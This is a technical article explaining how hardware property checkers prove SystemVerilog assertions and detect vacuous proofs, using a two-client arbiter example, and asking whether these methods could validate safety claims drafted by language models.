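# Hardware property checking as a model for validating assertions and safety claims written by language models

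## What are hardware assertions, and why compare them with a model's safety claims?

A hardware assertion is a short formal statement about how the signals of a digital circuit must behave over time. Engineers give the assertion and the circuit's design to a property checker, a program that tries either to prove the assertion for every state the design can reach or to find a counterexample. A counterexample is a concrete run of the circuit in which the assertion is false. Most engineers write their assertions in SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), which is part of a standard hardware language. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of projects that verify with assertions use SVA.

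Language models now write assertions, and they also write safety claims, which are prose statements that a system will not cause a given harm under given conditions. Either can be fluent but wrong. Chip engineers have a well-developed method for catching wrong assertions, which includes being suspicious of proofs that come too easily. Experts usually check safety claims by reading the document. How much of the engineers' method would work on safety claims is an open question.

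### From a document to a circuit

A chip starts as a document in which architects use ordinary language, tables and timing diagrams to describe what the chip must do, which signals it exchanges with its surroundings, and how fast and small it must be. From this document, designers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the circuit as registers (small stores of bits) and the logic that updates them on each clock cycle. Synthesis tools translate the RTL into logic gates, layout tools place and wire the gates, and a factory makes the chip.

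Mistakes that reach the factory are expensive because the maker may have to produce the chip again or recall it, so makers check designs early. Zheng and colleagues cite estimates that this checking accounts for 60–70% of development cost and schedule. They also cite a 2024 industry survey in which the average project had more than 14 verification engineers at its peak, compared with about 12 designers.

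Many errors can enter between the document and the RTL because a person has to interpret the document. Rereading the RTL is a weak way to find them, since it contains only what the designer decided. A second statement of the intended behaviour helps more, provided somebody writes it from the document without copying the RTL. It can be far shorter than the design because it describes what must be true, not how to make it true. Where it covers the same behaviour as the RTL, a mistake in either will make them disagree unless both writers made the same mistake.

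Writing the second statement can also expose gaps in the document. In *The Traditional Req/Ack Handshake, It's More Complicated Than You Think!*, Cohen (2024) set out to show different coding styles for a simple textbook exchange, a request followed by an acknowledgement. Cohen, who has written books on assertions, still found gaps in the requirements while writing them in SVA.

### The arbiter

A common teaching example is the two-input arbiter, which Foster (2020) uses in *Introduction to SystemVerilog Assertions*, a university lecture. Two clients share one resource, say a memory bus. Each client has a request wire, `req[0]` or `req[1]`, and the arbiter answers on a matching grant wire, `gnt[0]` or `gnt[1]`. Suppose the specification consists of two sentences:

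> The arbiter grants every request within three cycles. It never gives two grants at once.

A designer might turn them into this RTL, in which the right-hand bit of each pair belongs to client 0:

```systemverilog
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)              gnt <= 2'b00;                   // no grant
  else if (req == 2'b11)  gnt <= gnt[0] ? 2'b10 : 2'b01;  // both ask: alternate
  else                    gnt <= req;                     // one asks, or neither
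```

At each clock tick, the register `gnt` takes a new value. If only one client sends a request, that client gets the grant in the next cycle. If both send requests, the grant goes to client 1 when client 0 already has it, and to client 0 otherwise.

The same two sentences look like this in SVA:

```systemverilog
a_wait_0: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
                           req[0] |-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]);

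a_mutex:  assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
                           !(gnt[0] && gnt[1]));
```

A third assertion, `a_wait_1`, repeats `a_wait_0` for the other client.

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| `assert property` | What follows is an obligation on the design, in every cycle |
| `@(posedge clk)` | Sample the signals at each rising edge of the clock, once per cycle |
| `disable iff (reset)` | Suspend the check while the circuit is resetting |
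| `req[0]` | The trigger: client 0 is asking in this cycle |
| `\|->` | Implication: if the trigger is true now, the right-hand side must follow |
| `##[1:3]` | A delay range: at some point one to three cycles later |
| `!( … && … )` | Not both |

So a request in cycle 5 needs a grant in cycle 6, 7 or 8. If cycle 8 passes without one, the assertion is false. SVA also has the arrow `|=>`, which starts counting one cycle later, so `A |=> B` means the same as `A |-> ##1 B`.

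Beginners tend to leave out the implication. In *Arbiter Req and Grant*, a thread on an engineers' forum, a user had written `Req ##4 Gnt` to mean "a grant comes four cycles after a request" and asked how to stop the check from failing when there was no request. Without an implication, the assertion requires a request in every cycle. Foster's rule is never to assert a sequence of events without one. But with the implication, `a_wait_0` is true of any circuit if client 0 never makes a request.

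Verification engineers would call all three assertions "safety properties". YosysHQ's *Property Checking with SystemVerilog Assertions*, an application note from a maker of verification tools, gives the usual definition of a safety property as a requirement that something bad never happens. Its counterpart, a liveness property, requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request gets a grant. "Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm, so even a property about the colour of a pixel can be a safety property.

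### Intent, specification, design, assertion

Even this small translation settled several things that the two sentences leave open. With `##[1:3]`, a grant in the same cycle as the request does not count. A reader who takes the request's own cycle as the first of the three would write `##[0:2]`. The trigger `req[0]` is true in every cycle in which the wire is high, so a client that holds its wire high through cycles 5, 6 and 7 has made three requests. A single grant in cycle 8 satisfies all of them. With `$rose(req[0])`, which is true only in the cycle where the wire goes from 0 to 1, the same client has made one request. The first reply on the forum raised this point, asking what exactly the user meant by "when req is present".

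Cohen lists nine such questions about the textbook line `req |-> ##[1:5] ack`. One that matters for the arbiter above is whether a client may drop its request before it gets an answer. Suppose both clients make requests in cycle 1. Client 0 gets the grant in cycle 2, and client 1 permanently drops its request in that same cycle. Client 1 gets no grant in cycles 2, 3 or 4, so `a_wait_1` is false. If clients drop their requests only while they hold the grant, no client waits longer than two cycles with the same RTL. The specification doesn't define which kind of client to expect.

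It therefore helps to distinguish four things. The intent is what people want, presumably that neither client starves and that two clients never drive the bus together. They probably don't mind if a client that has withdrawn its request gets no grant. The specification is the two sentences somebody wrote down. The design is the RTL. The assertion is the formula. A property checker compares only the design and the assertion, so any comparison involving the intent or the specification happens only if a person makes it.

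The difference matters most when the writer of the assertion has read the RTL. If an arbiter has a bug that sometimes delays a grant to the fourth cycle, someone who derives the assertion from that code may well write `##[1:4]`, and the checker will prove it. Zheng and colleagues sort the language-model methods by whether the model reads the RTL. A model that works from the specification alone stays independent of the designer's errors, but has trouble finding the right signals and cycle counts. A model that also reads the RTL gets the names and timing right more easily, but may restate a bug as a requirement.

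### What is hidden from the model

Researchers who test language models on this task grade the assertions against a reference that they withhold from the model, called the hidden specification. The name can mislead, because current benchmarks usually give the model a prose specification and withhold only the formal reference.

The clearest case is *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 83 open-source designs. The model receives a natural-language specification *S* and returns a set of assertions, *A* = F(*S*). The grader then computes a list of scores, *V* = E(*A*, *R*gold, *R*bug), where *R*gold is the golden design, which the benchmark takes to be correct, and *R*bug stands for copies of it with deliberate faults. In a second task, the model also receives a design with five faults and has to write assertions that expose them, *A* = F(*S*, *R*bug). The model is not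 given the golden design in either task.

*LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) describes other benchmarks that give the model different inputs. AssertionBench provides the RTL, FVEval provides short descriptions of single assertions, and CVDP provides a test plan. Benchmarks can also differ in the reference they compare the model's answer with. In the part of FVEval that experts wrote by hand, each of the 79 descriptions comes with an expert's own assertion, and the model has to produce an equivalent one. Wu and colleagues object to any test that lets the model read the golden design. They argue that no real project has one when it needs assertions, so the test measures how well a model can paraphrase finished code. The objection seems right to the extent that assertions are meant to catch the designer's mistakes.

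Grading against a hidden golden design can penalize a defensible reading of the specification. A model given the two arbiter sentences might write `##[0:2]`, counting the request's own cycle as the first. If the golden arbiter sometimes grants in the third cycle after the request, the grader will mark the assertion false, although only the hidden design shows which cycle to count from. Ordinary engineering work has no golden design, and *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) describes the agreement between an assertion and a prose specification as difficult to quantify.

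### A claim in prose

Now take a sentence of another kind:

> The agent never deletes production data without a user's confirmation.

The agent is a language model that acts through software tools, here with access to a company's live database. The sentence resembles `a_mutex` in grammatical form because both rule out one kind of event in every run. It could appear in a safety argument (a structured case, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe), a hazard analysis or an audit report.

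Researchers have tried language models on much of this paperwork. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) proposes such a system for medical devices. It cites work on model-written safety cases for Baidu's self-driving software and on automating HAZOP, a structured search for hazards in industrial plants. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers model-written defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim.

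The best-documented recent case comes from the nuclear industry. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft document tool drafted one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a real test facility with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. Expert reviewers found the chapter an acceptable first draft and expected such drafts to halve the work. The evaluators also gave the prompt for one section to two chatbots running newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared all the results with the source documents. The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. The Microsoft tool, running on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, wrote 10,500, which no source document supports. Both newer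 models gave the correct number, but GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, and a reader who checked only the sentences on the page would not have noticed the omission.

Such documents are already moving toward regulators. *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026) reports that another tool took one day to turn the preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page draft in the form of a licence application. A team would normally need four to six weeks. A department spokesperson told the trade magazine Nuclear News that an expert then reviewed the draft and found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", or first version (*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). The department plans to add a reviewing agent that compares such drafts with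 the regulator's guidance.

The Idaho evaluators could catch the wrong leak rate because the right one was in a design document. There may be no such reference for the sentence about production data. The proposal to test is to treat that sentence the way a chip engineer treats an assertion written by a language model, by searching for a run that breaks it, checking whether it passed trivially, and grading it against a reference its writer has not seen.

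There are two reasons to doubt that this will work. First, the specification is written in prose that is hard to formalise. The arbiter's sentences have a handful of readings, and an engineer can write each one as a formula. "Deletes", "production data" and "confirmation" have many more readings, and there is no golden design to use in choosing among them. Second, nobody has a complete description of the agent and its surroundings that a program could search exhaustively. RTL describes the whole logical behaviour of a circuit, so a checker can in principle cover every state and every input. The agent's behaviour depends on a very large neural network, its tools and permissions, a changing database and whatever users type.

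## What does a property checker prove?

A property checker proves that a logical formula has no solution. It builds the formula from the design, the assumptions and the assertion so that any solution is a run of the circuit that breaks the assertion. If a solution exists, the checker prints it as a counterexample.

### The design as a transition system

The checker first turns the RTL into a transition system. A state *s* gives the value of every signal in the circuit during one clock cycle. The formula I(*s*) is true when the circuit can start in *s*, and the transition relation T(*s*, *s′*) is true when the circuit can move from *s* to *s′* in one cycle. The assertion becomes a formula P(*s*), which is true when *s* is acceptable.

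For the arbiter, a state contains the two grant bits and the two request bits. I requires `gnt` to be 00 and allows any request values. T fixes the next value of `gnt` according to the RTL but allows any next request values, because the clients choose them. The checker therefore has to consider every possible sequence of requests.

YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* warns that its tool does not treat the reset signal specially, so the engineer also has to write an assumption that the circuit begins with a reset. Without that assumption, `gnt` could start at 11, and `a_mutex` would fail in the first cycle. The examples below assume one reset just before the first state and none afterwards.

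Unlike `a_mutex`, which concerns a single state, `a_wait_0` concerns a request and the three cycles after it, so the checker adds a small counter, `age`, to the model. `age` is the number of cycles since client 0's oldest unanswered request. P is then false exactly when `age` is 3 and `gnt[0]` is 0. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) states that a similar construction works for most safety properties that engineers use in practice.

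With `age`, the arbiter's state has six bits, so a person could check all 64 combinations on paper. Larger designs can have too many states for this. A counter with *n* bits needs roughly in proportion to *n* gates, but it has 2ⁿ states. Instead of listing states one by one, modern checkers send questions about the whole system to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, or shows that there are none.

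### Searching up to a bound

Bounded model checking, which Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced in 1999, asks whether the circuit can break the assertion within *k* steps of its start. The checker makes *k* + 1 copies of the state and joins them into one formula:

```text
I(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1),sk) ∧ (¬P(s0) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sk))
```

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first part of the formula requires the states to form a real run from a legal start, and the bracketed part requires at least one of them to violate the assertion. A satisfying assignment gives a value to every signal in every cycle, so it is a counterexample that an engineer can replay. If the solver finds none, no run violates the assertion in its first *k* steps. The checker usually starts with *k* = 0 and raises it by one each time, so the first counterexample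 it finds is the shortest.

The 2003 survey by Biere and colleagues uses an example of two processes that share a resource, where 11 is the forbidden state in which both use it. After they add a faulty transition from 10 to 11, the formula for *k* = 2 has the solution 00, 10, 11, which shows the whole failure step by step.

The arbiter has no such fault, and `a_mutex` survives at every bound. `a_wait_0` survives for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At *k* = 4 the solver finds this run:

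| State | `req` (client 1, client 0) | `gnt` (client 1, client 0) | `age` |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 |
| s1 | 1 1 | 0 1 | 1 |
| s2 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 1 |
| s3 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 2 |
| s4 | 1 0 | 1 0 | 3 |

The cause is again a client that drops its request before it gets an answer. Client 0 is still requesting when it gets its first grant in s1, but it drops the request in s2 and has no grant from then on.

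Suppose the engineer decides that real clients do not behave like this and adds an assumption:

```systemverilog
m_hold_0: assume property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset)
                           req[0] |=> (req[0] || gnt[0]));
```

If client 0 made a request in the last cycle, it must now either still be requesting or hold the grant. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog* explains that the solver searches for a trace that makes an assertion false, while every assumption is true in every trace it produces. In the formula, `m_hold_0` removes transitions from T. The run in the table is no longer legal because client 0 has neither a request nor a grant in s2.

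The exact wording matters. An engineer could as easily have written `req[0] && !gnt[0] |=> req[0]`, meaning that a client that requests without holding the grant must keep requesting. The two versions are easy to confuse in English, but this one still allows the counterexample, because client 0 holds the grant in s1 and can therefore drop its request in s2.

### From a bound to every depth

With `m_hold_0` in place, the solver finds no counterexample at *k* = 4, 10, or 50, but none of these results rules out a failure at 51. In a finite system, some bound is large enough to cover every state the circuit can reach, and a search to that depth amounts to a full proof. That bound is hard to compute, though, and can be far too large to search.

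Induction offers a way around this. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described the form now known as *k*-induction. Its base case is the bounded check above: P holds in s0 to sk on every run from a legal start. The inductive step asks whether *k* + 1 acceptable states in a row can lead to an unacceptable one:

```text
P(s0) ∧ T(s0,s1) ∧ P(s1) ∧ … ∧ P(sk) ∧ T(sk,s(k+1)) ∧ ¬P(s(k+1))
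```

This formula omits I(s0), so the sequence may begin in any state, including ones the circuit can never reach. If it has no solution either, P holds forever, because the base case covers the first *k* + 1 states and the step extends P to each later state in turn.

`a_mutex` needs only ordinary induction (*k* = 0). The base case holds because `gnt` starts at 00. The step holds because, from any current state, the RTL sets `gnt` to 01 or 10 when both clients request and otherwise copies the request, which is then not 11, so the next state cannot contain two grants.

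`a_wait_0` takes more work, even with `m_hold_0`:

- At *k* = 0 the step fails. The solver proposes a state in which `age` is 2 but client 0 has neither a grant nor a request. With no request there is no grant in the next cycle either, `age` becomes 3, and P is false.
- At *k* = 1 it fails again. The solver puts a similar state in front, with `age` at 1 and still no grant or request.
- At *k* = 2 it succeeds. The solver now needs a state before the one where `age` is 1. The counter reaches 1 only if client 0 asked in the previous cycle, and then `m_hold_0` requires a request or a grant now. There is neither, so no such state exists.

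The arbiter can never produce the sequences at *k* = 0 and *k* = 1, even though they look like counterexamples. YosysHQ has an entry for users puzzled by a failure trace that does not start from reset. Unlike a base-case failure, which is a real violation, a failure of the inductive step only means that the tool could not complete the proof.

Raising *k* does not always help. If some unreachable states where P holds form a loop, and the loop has an exit to a state where P fails, the solver can find a counterexample to the induction step at any *k* by repeating the loop before exiting. Sheeran and colleagues therefore require all the states in the sequence to be different. With that restriction, induction can prove any true assertion about a finite design at some *k*, though that *k* may be too large to be practical.

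They tested the method on circuits from Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, checking that each optimised circuit behaved like a separately written description of it. Ordinary induction took about one second for a 64-bit counter, whose 2⁶⁴ states are far too many to list. An 11-bit counter with one, two or three pipeline stages (extra registers that delay the output) needed induction depths of 2, 6 and 10, and the time rose from 46 to 526 seconds.

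An engineer can also help the proof by adding an assertion. For the arbiter, a suitable assertion is "if `age` is above 0 and client 0 has no grant, client 0 is asking". It is true in the starting state, and T and `m_hold_0` preserve it from each cycle to the next. Once the checker has proved it, the checker can exclude the troublesome states and prove `a_wait_0` by ordinary induction.

IC3, also known as property directed reachability (PDR), looks for such helper facts automatically. Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, describes a checker that keeps a series of sets F0, F1, F2 and so on. F0 holds the initial states, and each later Fi contains at least every state the circuit can reach in *i* steps. The checker looks for a state in the last set that is one step away from a violation. It then tries to show that the circuit cannot reach this state within that many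 steps, and to find a short reason that also excludes many similar states. If a predecessor of the state prevents this, the checker tries to exclude the predecessor first. A chain of predecessors that leads back to an initial state is a counterexample. If two neighbouring sets become identical, no transition leads out of that set, and since it contains the initial states and no violation, the assertion is proved for all depths. Each query uses a single copy of T, so the formulas stay small, but according to Bradley a typical run on a nontrivial problem needs tens of thousands of queries. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton named the method PDR in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*. They found that bounded model checking was still better at finding counterexamples on average, though PDR found some deep ones that bounded model checking missed.

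### What each verdict allows an engineer to conclude

Tools differ in how they label their results. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs*, a paper by engineers at Samsung and the verification firm Oski, list three answers: a full proof, a failure with a trace, and an inconclusive result with a proof depth. It is useful to separate two more cases. A full proof may be vacuous, and an inconclusive result may come from a failed proof attempt as well as from a search that stopped at a chosen bound. The arbiter can produce all five:

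| Verdict | Example | What an engineer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | `a_wait_0` with `m_hold_0` | No run of any length that obeys the assumptions violates the assertion. |
| Proved vacuously | `a_wait_0` with an assumption that `req[0]` is always 0 | The assertion is true, but only because client 0 never asks. The proof is no evidence about how the arbiter treats a request. |
| Falsified | `a_wait_0` without `m_hold_0`, at *k* = 4 | At least one run obeys the assumptions and violates the assertion. The fault may lie in the design, the assumptions or the assertion. |
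| Bounded | `a_wait_0` without `m_hold_0`, stopped at *k* = 3 | No violation occurs within three steps of the start. A longer one may exist, and here it does. |
| Undetermined | `a_wait_0` with `m_hold_0`, if induction stops at *k* = 1 | The assertion may be true or false. Only the base case counts as evidence, and only up to its bound. |

A tool may well print the same word for a vacuous proof as for any other, so the engineer has to check for vacuity separately. With bounded results, users are more likely to undervalue what the tool has proved. Kim and colleagues complain that users have traditionally ignored these results and that commercial tools encourage this by labelling them "inconclusive" or "explored". But a proof depth of N guarantees that any failure takes more than N cycles. Whether N is large enough depends on how many cycles the design needs to show all its relevant behaviour.

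### What a proof leaves open

Even the strongest verdict depends on what the engineer gave the checker, starting with the model of the design. In YosysHQ's single-clock mode, for instance, the tool ignores the clock signal's value and treats all registers as updating at the same moment. So a proof in that mode is no evidence about a chip in which the clock reaches one register late.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. The proof of `a_wait_0` covers only clients that obey `m_hold_0`, and it doesn't show that the real clients do. Engineers often try to address this by proving the assumption as an assertion about the neighbouring block. The proofs then depend on each other, and Biere and colleagues point out in their 2003 survey that a missed counterexample in one block can invalidate the whole argument.

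Finally, the checker does not compare the assertion with the intent. Biere and colleagues ask: "How can you know if what you wrote fully captures what you meant?" Suppose a language model, asked to formalise the rule that the arbiter grants every request within three cycles, writes this for client 0:

```systemverilog
req[0] |-> ##[1:3] (gnt[0] || gnt[1])
```

The checker will prove it without needing `m_hold_0`. The proof is not vacuous, since client 0 can make a request and a grant follows, but the grant may go to client 1. The assertion would also hold for an arbiter that answered every request from either client with a grant to client 1, leaving client 0 to wait forever.

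## When does a proved assertion say nothing?

An engineer who wants to check the arbiter with client 1 alone might add a temporary assumption that keeps client 0 quiet:

```systemverilog
m_quiet_0: assume property (@(posedge clk) !req[0]);
```

If the engineer forgets to remove it, `a_wait_0` (client 0 gets a grant within three cycles) passes vacuously and would pass even for an arbiter whose grant wires are stuck at 0. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) point out in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that the environment alone then makes the property true, whatever system it is connected to. Similarly, the claim that an agent never deletes production data without a user's confirmation is true of any agent with no access to a database.

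Beatty and Bryant called this problem antecedent failure in *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994). The antecedent is the left-hand side of an implication, here the trigger `req[0]`.

The problem is easy to miss because a proof gives an engineer nothing to look at. A failed assertion comes with a counterexample, but most tools supplied no comparable run after a success, as Armoni, Fix and colleagues noted in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, a 2003 paper from Intel and two universities. Engineers wrote their own checks to make up for this. In SVA, `cover property (@(posedge clk) req[0])` makes the tool search for a run in which client 0 makes a request, and with `m_quiet_0` in force the tool will report that there is none. Armoni and colleagues thought hand-written checks were the prevailing method in industry and found the method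 rather unsystematic, since somebody has to think of the right check for each assertion.

### Replacing parts of the formula

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh (2001), in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking*, gave a definition that a tool can apply without such help. They worked at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. Let φ be a formula that holds in a model M, and let ψ be a subformula, meaning any part of φ that is itself a formula. Then ψ affects φ in M if some replacement for ψ changes the truth value of φ. The formula is vacuous in M if it has at least one subformula that does not affect it:

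```text
ψ does not affect φ in M:   M satisfies φ[ψ ← ψ′] for every formula ψ′
φ passes vacuously in M:    M satisfies φ, and some ψ in φ does not affect φ in M
```

Here φ[ψ ← ψ′] is φ with ψ′ in place of ψ. A tool can't try every ψ′, because there are infinitely many. In logics where each subformula has a polarity, it only has to try one. A subformula has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations, and negative polarity if the number is odd. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so B is positive and A is negative.

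Making a positive subformula harder to satisfy never makes the whole formula easier to satisfy. Nothing is harder to satisfy than `false`, so a formula that still holds with `false` in that position would hold with anything there. For a negative subformula, such as the trigger of an implication, the most demanding replacement is `true`, which makes the trigger always active.

`a_wait_0` has two signals to test. The table shows the result with `m_quiet_0` and the result when `m_hold_0` replaces it. `m_hold_0` is the assumption that client 0 keeps requesting until it gets a grant.

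| Replacement | Test formula | With `m_quiet_0` | With `m_hold_0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gnt[0]` by false | `req[0] \|-> ##[1:3] 1'b0` | Proved | Counterexample |
| `req[0]` by true | `1'b1 \|-> ##[1:3] gnt[0]` | Counterexample | Counterexample |

The formula in the first row holds only if client 0 never makes a request. With `m_quiet_0` it holds, so `gnt[0]` has no effect on `a_wait_0` and the pass is vacuous. With `m_hold_0` the solver finds a run in which client 0 makes a request in one cycle, receives the grant in the next and then stays idle. The checker has already proved `a_wait_0`, so any run with a request and three more cycles must also contain a grant to client 0. The counterexample to the test formula is therefore a witness for the original assertion, a run that triggers and satisfies it.

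Looking at witnesses can reveal mistakes that the vacuity test does not flag. The mistaken assertion `req[0] |-> ##[1:3] (gnt[0] || gnt[1])` accepts a grant to either client. Without `m_hold_0`, every replacement in it produces a counterexample, so it passes non-vacuously. Replacing `gnt[1]` with false turns it into `a_wait_0`, and the solver returns the run in which client 0 drops its request too early. In that run, which serves as a witness for the mistaken assertion, client 0 requests the grant and client 1 holds it for the next three cycles. An engineer who looks at this witness should see that something is wrong.

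The engineer doesn't need to find the problem with `m_hold_0` by hand. The checker proves the version without `gnt[1]` and reports that `gnt[1]` has no effect, which points to the assertion that somebody should have written.

Beer and colleagues reported that in the first verification runs of new hardware designs at IBM, about 20% of formulas were trivially valid, and the cause was always a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. Among the formulas that passed non-trivially, examining a witness exposed a problem in about 10%. These figures come from one laboratory and apply to first runs, when the assumptions are presumably at their roughest. Still, they are a good reason to check what a new proof depends on before accepting it.

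### When the same signal appears twice

The shortcut with `true` and `false` fails when a signal has both polarities. Suppose the engineer checks `m_hold_0` as an assertion about the client:

```systemverilog
req[0] |=> (req[0] || gnt[0])
```

`req[0]` occurs negatively on the left of the formula and positively on the right. The formula holds trivially if both occurrences are replaced with true or both with false. A tool that tried only these two constants would conclude that `req[0]` is irrelevant, although the assertion is mainly about that signal. Replacing `req[0]` with a signal that is 1 in one cycle and 0 in the next would make the formula false whenever client 0 has no grant.

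Armoni and colleagues solve this by replacing the signal with a new variable that may take any value in any cycle. This adds only one variable to the model, and the checker then looks for a sequence of values that makes the formula false. They also recommend testing each occurrence of the signal separately. In the formula "p implies p", for instance, changing both occurrences of p together never affects the result in any model, but changing just one may.

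### Thorough tests find more bugs and more noise

IBM's original method replaced one part of each formula, roughly the right-hand side of the implication. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002) replaced every elementary part in turn and showed what IBM's method could miss.

Their main example was a floating-point multiplier that takes three clock cycles per operation. Most of its properties had the form "if p holds now, q holds three cycles later". IBM's test replaces q with false, and the resulting property fails if any run begins with p. The model had such a run for each of these properties, so the test found nothing wrong.

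The thorough test gave a different picture. One property stated that if an operation starts with two valid inputs, the output is valid, where "valid" means that a number is not a denormal (a very small number in a special format, which this multiplier does not support). Of 24 replacements in this property, 20 still passed. Purandare and Somenzi traced the passes to three things:

- The environment never assigned a value to one of the multiplier's inputs, `start`.
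- The top bit of the exponent could be wrong because a calculation overflowed.
- The output was valid in every reachable state, so the condition about the inputs was unnecessary and a stronger property was available.

So the same formula contained clues to a faulty environment and a faulty design, and IBM's test missed both. The unnecessary condition involved no fault, but finding it let the engineer replace the property with a stricter one.

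Some vacuous passes give no reason to change the property. Purandare and Somenzi use the example of the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which people around a table share the chopsticks between them. Each philosopher in the model is thinking, holding the left chopstick, holding the right one, or holding both. The property requires that two neighbours never hold the same chopstick. If the model stores each philosopher's state as two bits, one per chopstick, then "right or both" means that the right-hand bit is 1. The thorough test correctly reports parts of the formula as redundant, but the shorter formula is equivalent to the long one, so rewriting it would gain nothing. Purandare and Somenzi accept such reports as a reasonable drawback of the test and say that most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification.

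The arbiter has a pass that falls between these cases. `##[1:3] gnt[0]` means a grant after one, two or three cycles, and a tool can test the three possibilities separately. With `m_hold_0`, client 0 never waits longer than two cycles, so the third possibility is never needed. The engineer could tighten the assertion to `##[1:2]`, but the specification allows three cycles, so a faster arbiter isn't a problem. The tighter assertion might also fail on a later version of the design that is slower but still correct.

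Vacuity tests can also take much longer than the proof. Armoni and colleagues timed the tests on seven properties from processor designs. For one property, the proof took 611 seconds and the four vacuity tests took 16,132 seconds with the same checker. A bounded checker refuted all four test formulas in 25 seconds, because the test formulas for a non-vacuous property have counterexamples. A bounded search cannot settle a test formula that is true, and for four other properties the bounded checker had not settled every test after eight hours.

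*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015), co-written by one of IBM's original authors, takes a less sweeping view of vacuity. It cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem. Some definitions also need slow algorithms, so a user might wait a long time for a result of no interest. Ben-David and colleagues therefore propose checking for a narrower kind of vacuity, temporal antecedent failure, which extends the idea of a trigger that never occurs to conditions that unfold over several cycles. For example, a trigger might require a request, then a grant, then a release, in a design that never reaches the release. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property, and detecting it adds negligibly to the total running time.

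This fits IBM's earlier claim that vacuous passes always revealed a real problem, because the early test mostly caught dead triggers. The harmless cases above came from tests of finer parts of a formula. Engineers should still check more than triggers, given the overflow in the multiplier. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues observe in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* that practitioners use various definitions of vacuity and that none is superior to all the others.

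### Finding the assumptions responsible

Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* on vacuous proofs describes three sources of vacuity. The trigger may contradict itself, for instance by requiring a signal and its opposite at once, which is easy to overlook when the signal changes its name between blocks. The assumptions may rule out the trigger. Or the assertion and the design may describe different behavior. In Siemens' example, the assertion describes a traffic light that goes straight from red to green, but the controller flashes yellow in between.

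Over-constraint is the hardest of these to trace by reading, because a large project can have hundreds of assumptions and each may look reasonable. Take two for client 0:

```systemverilog
m_keep_0:  assume property (@(posedge clk) req[0] && !gnt[0] |=> req[0]);
m_pulse_0: assume property (@(posedge clk) req[0] |=> !req[0]);
```

The first requires a client without a grant to keep requesting. The second limits every request to a single cycle. Either would be a sensible convention for a bus, but they conflict. The arbiter starts with no grants, so if client 0 ever makes a request, it must both request and not request in the following cycle. No run can continue past the request, so `a_wait_0` passes because no run reaches its three-cycle deadline.

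A cover statement for `req[0]` may not reveal this, since a bounded search can stop at the request itself, one cycle before the contradiction. The test formula `req[0] |-> ##[1:3] 1'b0` does reveal it, because the checker proves the formula.

An earlier post, Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* on over-constraint, describes how to find the cause of a vacuous assertion. The engineer first removes all the assumptions and runs the checker. Any assertion that is still vacuous has a problem of its own or does not fit the design. The engineer then restores the assumptions, and any assertion that becomes vacuous does so because of them. Next, the engineer keeps half of the assumptions and runs the checker again. If the vacuity persists, the cause is in that half, and if it disappears, the engineer tries the other half. Repeating this isolates one bad assumption among 1,000 in at most 15 runs.

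The method comes from Anshul Jain, an engineer at the verification firm Oski. Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs*, a summary of Jain's article, states the goal as finding a minimal set of constraints that is enough to cause the failure. That set may contain more than one constraint. If `m_keep_0` and `m_pulse_0` fall into different halves, neither half is vacuous by itself. The engineer can then keep one half complete and divide the other until a single assumption from it is enough to bring the vacuity back, then do the same with the first half. This only identifies the conflict, and which of the two assumptions is wrong depends on how real clients behave.

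Jain's summary also claims more broadly that most missed bugs in industrial model checking can be traced to a failing cover, meaning that an event that should be possible is not. Armoni and colleagues had a similar experience at Intel. Vacuity checks helped mostly where engineers had cut away part of a model or added assumptions to make the proof feasible, and had accidentally removed something important. In one design, a wrong assumption held a single signal constant, and a long property about consecutive events passed for that reason alone.

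All of these tests can miss milder over-constraint. If an assumption rules out simultaneous requests from the two clients, `a_wait_0` and `a_mutex` both pass, and both have witnesses. But the line of RTL that alternates between the clients never runs, and detecting that requires measuring coverage.

### Vacuous assertions from language models

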